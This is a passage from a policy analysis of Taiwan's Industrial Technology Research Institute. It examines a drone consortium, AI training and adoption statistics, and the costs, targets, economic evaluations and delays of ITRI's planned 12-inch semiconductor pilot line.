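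In June 2026, ITRI formed the Taiwan Unmanned Vehicle System Development Consortium with about 30 firms, including several major drone makers (Liao, *ITRI and 30 firms form Taiwan consortium to accelerate unmanned vehicle R&D*, 2026). The members want to develop key technologies in Taiwan and sell abroad, at a time when some buyers are looking for supply chains without Chinese parts. ITRI has returned to much the same method it used with chip designers in 2003.

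ITRI has itself developed communications relays for groups of aircraft and a way to map large areas in three dimensions, and it worked with service companies to use them in disaster surveys and rescue. *ITRI showcases AI robots, drones to push commercialization in southern Taiwan* (Kuo, 2026) describes an event ITRI held in Tainan in September 2026, where research teams and start-ups showed 25 technologies in AI, robotics and unmanned vehicles. The organisers arranged meetings with possible business partners, so at least some of the technologies still needed customers. The consortium is too new to judge. Export orders for its members would be a better sign of success than the number of firms that joined, but it would still be hard to separate the effect of ITRI's help from that of demand for drones without Chinese parts.

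### Official AI testing and the AI Basic Act

The second action plan assigned the Ministry of Digital Affairs to set up an AI evaluation centre. The ministry also sets the frameworks and standards for evaluating AI products, and helps other regulators identify risks and write rules for their sectors. The legal basis is the AI Basic Act, which came into force in January 2026. The ministry does not mention ITRI in its outline of this work.

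ITRI may still have a role as a contractor. It tests products for industry in other fields, and the digital minister sits on its board. But testing for a ministry would not give ITRI authority to decide which AI systems are safe. Its closest link to trustworthy AI is probably through the Department of Industrial Technology's work on false answers, which is research for companies rather than official testing.

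A large testing role might also create a conflict of interest for ITRI, since it develops AI with the companies whose products it would be testing. Test laboratories often manage this by separating development staff from testing staff, and Taiwan could do the same. The division of work may change anyway. In May 2026 the cabinet said it would set up a national AI strategy committee and draft the country's first AI development blueprint, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan to establish national AI strategy committee* (2026).

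### The 33,000 people trained

The cabinet's science office credits the first plan with training 33,000 people. AI Taiwan's *Cabinet plans to develop the nation's AI industry* gives the original goal as 1,000 advanced researchers and 5,000 AI professionals by 2021. The reported total is more than five times that goal, but the two are hard to compare because the digital ministry describes the people trained as "AI application talent", a much looser category than researchers or professionals. Neither the office nor the ministry explains how long someone had to study to count.

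Even if the total includes all 2,482 of the science ministry's graduates, they would make up only 7.5% of it. Most of the other 30,000 or so people presumably took shorter or less advanced courses. Such courses can be valuable, since a factory may need someone who can use an AI tool more than someone who can design one, but they do not show that the plan met its original goal five times over.

ITRI may have trained some of the 33,000, but the total is not broken down by training body, and there is more evidence that universities, companies and the Institute for Information Industry ran the courses.

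In late 2024 the Ministry of Economic Affairs set a more ambitious target of 200,000 AI specialists, as Hsu reported in *Taiwan Launches Ambitious Plan for AI Industrial Future* (2024). In an April 2025 draft, the ministry proposed training 25,000 people a year through institutes and schools, so the scheme alone would take eight years to reach 200,000. Recent graduates would train for eight months and then spend four in a company, while people changing jobs would train for only two months before their four in a company. If the ministry counts both groups as specialists, the new total will be as hard to interpret as the old one.

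### How many companies use AI

The other headline result is that 48.7% of companies had deployed AI by the end of the first plan. The science office said the plan had "contributed to" this, and the digital ministry repeats the figure without saying who surveyed the companies or what counted as deploying AI.

The official figure that nearly half of all companies had deployed AI in 2021 does not fit well with the ministry's later numbers. In 2023, 12.3% of manufacturers used AI, as did 32.5% of companies in the ministry's "digital economy" category, which includes retail, media, information services and health care. Both groups are large and both are far below half, so the surveys must have covered different companies or used different definitions. VentureBeat's *A quarter of Taiwanese companies are well into their AI journey* (2021) reported that 67.6% of respondents to a private survey could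 not get the data they needed for their business applications. The quarter in its headline does not disprove the official figure, because being "well into" AI is a stricter test than having deployed some, but it suggests that much of the reported deployment was shallow.

The 48.7% figure is also weak evidence of the plan's effect, and even weaker evidence of ITRI's. The government's AI grants reached about 30 firms over several years. Training and advice reached more, but the figure includes the many companies that would have bought AI software anyway.

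The digital ministry bases its definition of AI adoption for its newer targets on a 2023 survey by Taiwan's Artificial Intelligence Foundation. The survey sorted companies into four stages: those that had heard of AI but did not know how to use it, those considering it, those that had a goal and had started trials, and those already using it to solve problems across the company. The ministry counts the last two stages as adoption, so a manufacturer only testing an AI tool counts the same as one that runs its factory with AI.

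The target for AI adoption in manufacturing is 50% by 2028. Reaching it from 12.3% in 2023 would require adoption to rise by about 7.5 percentage points a year, to roughly 35% by the end of 2026. The ministry planned yearly surveys to track this, but the 2023 baseline does not show whether manufacturers have kept that pace.

The target may well be easier to meet than it looks, because generative AI has become so cheap and common since 2023 that many companies could pass the ministry's test by trying an ordinary chatbot for a defined task. Direct government help will account for little of the increase. Taiwan has tens of thousands of manufacturers, so even if all 1,400 companies due to use the Department of Industrial Technology's models were manufacturers, they would add at most a few percentage points. A better test of ITRI's contribution would be whether the small factories it worked with,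 directly or through integrators, still use the systems a few years later.

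## ITRI's work under the chip programme

The chip programme is a better test of ITRI than the AI plan, because the economic ministry has published a detailed plan for one of ITRI's main tasks under the programme, a pilot line for 12-inch wafers (the size that modern chip factories use). The ministry's plan includes costs, targets and the assumptions behind them.

### The programme and its leadership

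The government planned to spend NT$300 billion on the programme over ten years, including NT$12 billion in 2024, the first year, according to the Executive Yuan's *Taiwan to secure tech advantage with NT$300 billion chip innovation program* (2023). That leaves an average of NT$32 billion a year for the other nine years. The programme's first aim is to combine generative AI with chips so that other industries can develop new products. The government also wants to train more people and recruit researchers from abroad, speed up the development of technologies such as heterogeneous integration (putting different kinds of chip in one package), and attract foreign start-ups and investors.

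The science council leads the programme. It drafted the plans with the National Development Council and four ministries, including economic affairs, and set a first phase of five years, according to TIPLO's *Taiwan National Science and Technology Council’s Taiwan Chip-Driven Industrial Innovation Program* (2023). ITRI therefore does part of its work for a programme that its own ministry, economic affairs, does not run, although Wu Tsung-tsong, who headed the council at the time, now chairs ITRI. The economic ministry pays for the pilot line's building, and the chip programme pays for the equipment.

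### ITRI and the Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute

The science council has its own chip laboratory, the Taiwan Semiconductor Research Institute (TSRI), which mainly serves universities. TSRI gives research teams ready-made processor designs to build into their chips, and tools for testing a design before manufacture.

Peter Hong, head of the council's engineering department, described the current division of work in the Taipei Times article *Taiwan steps up chip R&D, homegrown design software* (2026). Seven university institutes will get subsidies for equipment. Two institutes in the group that includes TSRI plan a line for testing processes below 1 nanometre, which would make denser chips than TSMC's current 2-nanometre process. ITRI will build its line for start-ups and smaller firms that need many different chips in small quantities.

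Under the ministry's plan, ITRI and TSRI would also work on the same chips. TSRI would help universities share the cost of masks, the stencils factories use to print circuits. A commercial factory would make the logic chips, and ITRI would then add experimental memory on top.

This division is sensible, but ITRI and TSRI have had trouble sharing equipment. In early 2024, Chuang and Ke reported in *NSTC allocates NT$20 billion to support infrastructure for 12-inch chip equipment* that a Taiwanese chip company would donate 12-inch tools to TSRI. Some academics doubted that universities had enough designs to keep the tools in use. The donor was TSMC, and some of its tools later went to ITRI, as Chuang and Chen reported in *TSMC equipment donation split between two institutes as TSRI expansion hits roadblock*.

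The arrangement was still changing in September 2026. *Taiwan's chip research agencies overlap on two new 300mm fabs* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the two institutes' plans for new 12-inch factories overlapped. Eight days later, *TSMC reconsiders 12-inch equipment donation as Taiwan overhauls scope of research partnership* (Chuang, 2026) reported that the donation might change and that the science council had not yet approved the related budget for 2027. The council's head, Wu Cheng-wen, said the partnership with both institutes continued but the location had shifted. It is unclear whether this affects the three tools TSMC had agreed to give ITRI.

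ITRI also has a task in electronic design automation (EDA), the software that chip designers rely on to lay out and check circuits. A few foreign companies dominate the EDA market, but Hong sees an opening in tools for advanced packaging, which are less developed. Universities will write the main packaging tools, and ITRI will combine them with tools from industry on a cloud platform. ITRI laid some of the groundwork through its earlier Hi-CHIP alliance of companies working on packages that contain several chips.

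### Customers for the pilot line

The Ministry of Economic Affairs (經濟部) explains the need for the pilot line in *先進半導體研發基地建置中長程個案計畫* (plan for an advanced semiconductor research base), which it revised in October 2025. The intended customers are small chip-design firms, start-ups and researchers. Taiwanese makers of equipment and materials could also use the line to prove that their products work on 12-inch wafers. ITRI would help customers with trial production and small batches, as well as renting out space.

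Even in Taiwan, which has more chip factories than almost anywhere, these customers need a public one because commercial factories make their money by running standard processes on large numbers of wafers and have little reason to interrupt production for a few experimental ones. Chuang and Ke reported that most start-ups could not afford a first run at TSMC or get a place in UMC's schedule. The AI boom has made access harder. With TSMC running almost nonstop, universities have found it hard to work with the company and have turned to public institutes, according to Chuang (2026) in *National Center for Instrumentation Research helps academia break 2D materials bottleneck*.

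ITRI has 8-inch equipment, but 12-inch tools are too large and heavy for its existing buildings at Hsinchu. A process that works on 8-inch wafers usually needs more development before a 12-inch factory can adopt it.

### What the line can make

The ministry expects the line to handle processes of 65 nanometres and below. The line's main lithography equipment will print circuits with 193-nanometre ultraviolet light. Engineers can print finer patterns than one exposure allows by splitting a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and printing them in turn. The ministry hopes to reach 28 nanometres this way after further research.

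In the plan, the ministry compares Taiwan's research laboratories with imec, the Belgian chip-research centre. It says imec has extreme-ultraviolet equipment for 3-nanometre research, while Taiwan's laboratories can manage only 200 nanometres. This gap is not very relevant to the project, because ITRI's line would still be far behind imec's, and a design firm making a sensor or a new type of memory may not need 3-nanometre equipment.

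The line would work mostly at 28 nanometres and above, the same range in which the ministry warns that Chinese investment will squeeze Taiwanese firms' profits. The ministry presents the line as a way for these firms to move into advanced processes, but it would help them escape the price war only if they used it to add something new, such as silicon photonics, magnetic memory or chips stacked in three dimensions. The ministry lists these uses, along with computing in memory, and they are a better argument for the line than its circuit size.

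The line may also do less than "trial production" implies. ITRI has described its service as back-end-of-line work at 28 to 90 nanometres, according to Evertiq (2026), an electronics news site. This is the stage when a factory adds the metal wiring above the transistors, and ITRI would also add new kinds of memory here. If ITRI offers only this stage, customers will still need a commercial factory to make the transistors, so the line would only partly help a start-up that cannot get into UMC's schedule.

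### Costs and targets

The ministry's budget for the building is NT$688 million. ITRI contributes about NT$73 million for planning and demolition, and the chip programme provides equipment worth about NT$2.76 billion. The total is roughly NT$3.5 billion, a little over 1% of the whole programme.

The head of the Department of Industrial Technology, Kuo Chao-chung, gave a higher total of NT$3.77 billion at the groundbreaking, according to Focus Taiwan's *ITRI breaks ground on NT$3.77 billion advanced chip R&D base* (2026). This included the same NT$688 million for the building, plus NT$3.08 billion for "cleanroom facilities". If the cleanroom figure includes the equipment, that part of the cost has risen by about NT$320 million. If not, the full cost is nearer NT$6.6 billion.

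The table lists the ministry's targets for the first five years and its assumptions about use, income and running costs. The hours are calculated from the value the ministry assigns to firms' use of the line.

| | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry projects | 3 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Academic projects | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Induced investment (NT$ billion) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
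| Hours of use by firms | 400 | 630 | 880 | 1,150 | 1,410 |
| Income (NT$ million) | 3.5 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| Running costs (NT$ million) | 22.5 | 22.8 | 23.2 | 23.6 | 30.0 |

The targets total 88 industry projects and NT$4.4 billion of induced investment, meaning money that companies put into chip technology because of the line. But the 1,410 hours in 2032 are only enough for about six firms to use the line for 235 hours each. To reach the target of 30 projects, each firm would have to run five, with 47 hours per project.

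ITRI's income in 2032 works out at about NT$153,000 per industry project, while the ministry expects each project to lead to NT$50 million of investment. A firm ready to invest that much could surely pay ITRI more, so either the fees are far too low or the ministry is too optimistic about the investment.

### The 60-year evaluation

The ministry's financial evaluation compares income and costs over 60 years of operation, discounting future sums at 1.6% a year, roughly the interest rate on 20-year government bonds. On these assumptions, the line loses NT$1.66 billion in present value and earns back 53% of the investment. Its income first covers its running costs in 2045. The ministry accepts that the line cannot pay for itself.

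Even this result rests on generous assumptions. The evaluation's 60-year period is the expected life of the concrete building, but equipment makes up 80% of the investment. The ministry allows 2% of the combined cost every ten years for maintenance and nothing for new tools, although ITRI built its first chip plant, for three-inch wafers, less than 60 years ago. The running costs also leave out wafers, chemicals and the engineers' wages.

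The long period matters because 85% of the income arrives after 2057. The ministry assumes prices will rise by 2% a year, faster than its discount rate, so income in 2087 counts for more than income with the same buying power in 2028. A higher discount rate or a shorter life would make the loss larger relative to the investment.

The ministry also did an economic evaluation, which counts benefits to society, because a public laboratory can be worth building even if it loses money. It used a discount rate of 3.7% and found NT$2.05 of benefit for every NT$1 of cost. But 79% of the undiscounted benefits are the output of the line's own staff. The ministry assumes there will eventually be 150 of them and values their work at the average for professional and technical services. It does not count their wages as a cost or subtract what they would have produced in other jobs, although engineers in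 Hsinchu have plenty of other employers. Without the staff's output, the benefit-cost ratio falls to about 0.5.

Nearly all the remaining benefit comes from firms sharing the line instead of buying their own equipment. The ministry values this at NT$54,000 an hour, based on the cost of running a cleanroom. At that rate, the 3,600 hours available each year would cost NT$194 million to provide, nearly nine times the running costs the ministry expects in 2028. It predicts income of only about NT$3,300 per hour of use in 2032.

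The two evaluations also contain conflicting forecasts. In the economic evaluation, firms' use of the line falls by 3% a year from 2038 as the tools age and other services appear, while in the financial one, income rises by 20% a year from 2039 to 2048. Licence fees might explain some of the difference, but the ministry gives no breakdown. It also reports a 4% annual return in the economic evaluation, although its yearly figures imply about 8%. Not all the errors favour the project, but they suggest that nobody checked the calculations closely.

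### Why the opening slipped

ITRI originally planned to open the line in the first half of 2027. The ministry now gives an opening date of January 2028 and attributes the delay to three changes that together added a year of work.

Environmental groups had raised concerns about ITRI's wastewater, and in June 2024 the environment ministry asked the institute to improve its treatment. ITRI set targets for reducing wastewater and added a treatment system to the building, which delayed the design contract by three months. ITRI was also reconsidering the space it needed, because chip companies had begun offering equipment.

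The site is about 500 metres from the active Hsincheng fault. Lithography tools need an extremely steady floor, since slight vibration can spoil measurements and reduce the number of working chips. The architects recommended more drilling, which took another three months, and a stricter vibration limit for the lithography area. They then replaced the planned steel frame with stiffer reinforced concrete, which added six months. The ministry expects the building's cost to stay the same, because savings on steel should roughly offset the extra concrete, labour and scaffolding.

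These changes are reasonable, but ITRI could have foreseen some of them. The plan approved in November 2024 left parts of the geological assessment blank until ITRI had drilling results. Its original timetable was also already out of date, because it scheduled the building design for completion that same month, and ITRI did not award the design contract until March 2025.

ITRI broke ground on 10 February 2026, about two months after the start date in the revised plan. In September 2026, Chuang still said the building would be completed at the end of 2027 and begin opening in phases in the first quarter of 2028. The ministry scheduled the main structure for 2026 and the interior for 2027, with cleanroom equipment arriving only in December 2027. That leaves a month to install and adjust the equipment before the official opening, so ITRI will probably offer only some services at first.

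### How much the line would add

The line would probably not exist without public money. The ministry concluded that private investors would not build it, which is plausible because the project earns back about half its investment. This fits the argument that ITRI should provide equipment that many small firms need but none can justify buying.

That does not show how much the line will change what those firms do. Without it, some might wait for a place at UMC, use a foreign laboratory or redesign their chip for a standard process. The ministry did not compare the line with cheaper ways to help them, such as buying production slots from commercial factories or expanding access to TSRI. It wrote that there were no alternatives because ITRI lacked space for 12-inch tools, which explains why ITRI needed a new building but does not show that the firms needed ITRI.

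The NT$4.4 billion target has the same weakness. It exceeds the planned cost of the line, but it is company spending, not a return to the public, and companies might have spent some of it anyway. Kuo also expects the line to shorten product development by about 30%. ITRI would need to measure that reduction against similar projects elsewhere to show a real benefit.

ITRI could easily collect better evidence by asking each customer, before a project starts, which factories it had approached, what they had quoted and what it would do if ITRI turned it down. A few products from firms that UMC had refused would be much stronger evidence for the line than 30 projects in a year.
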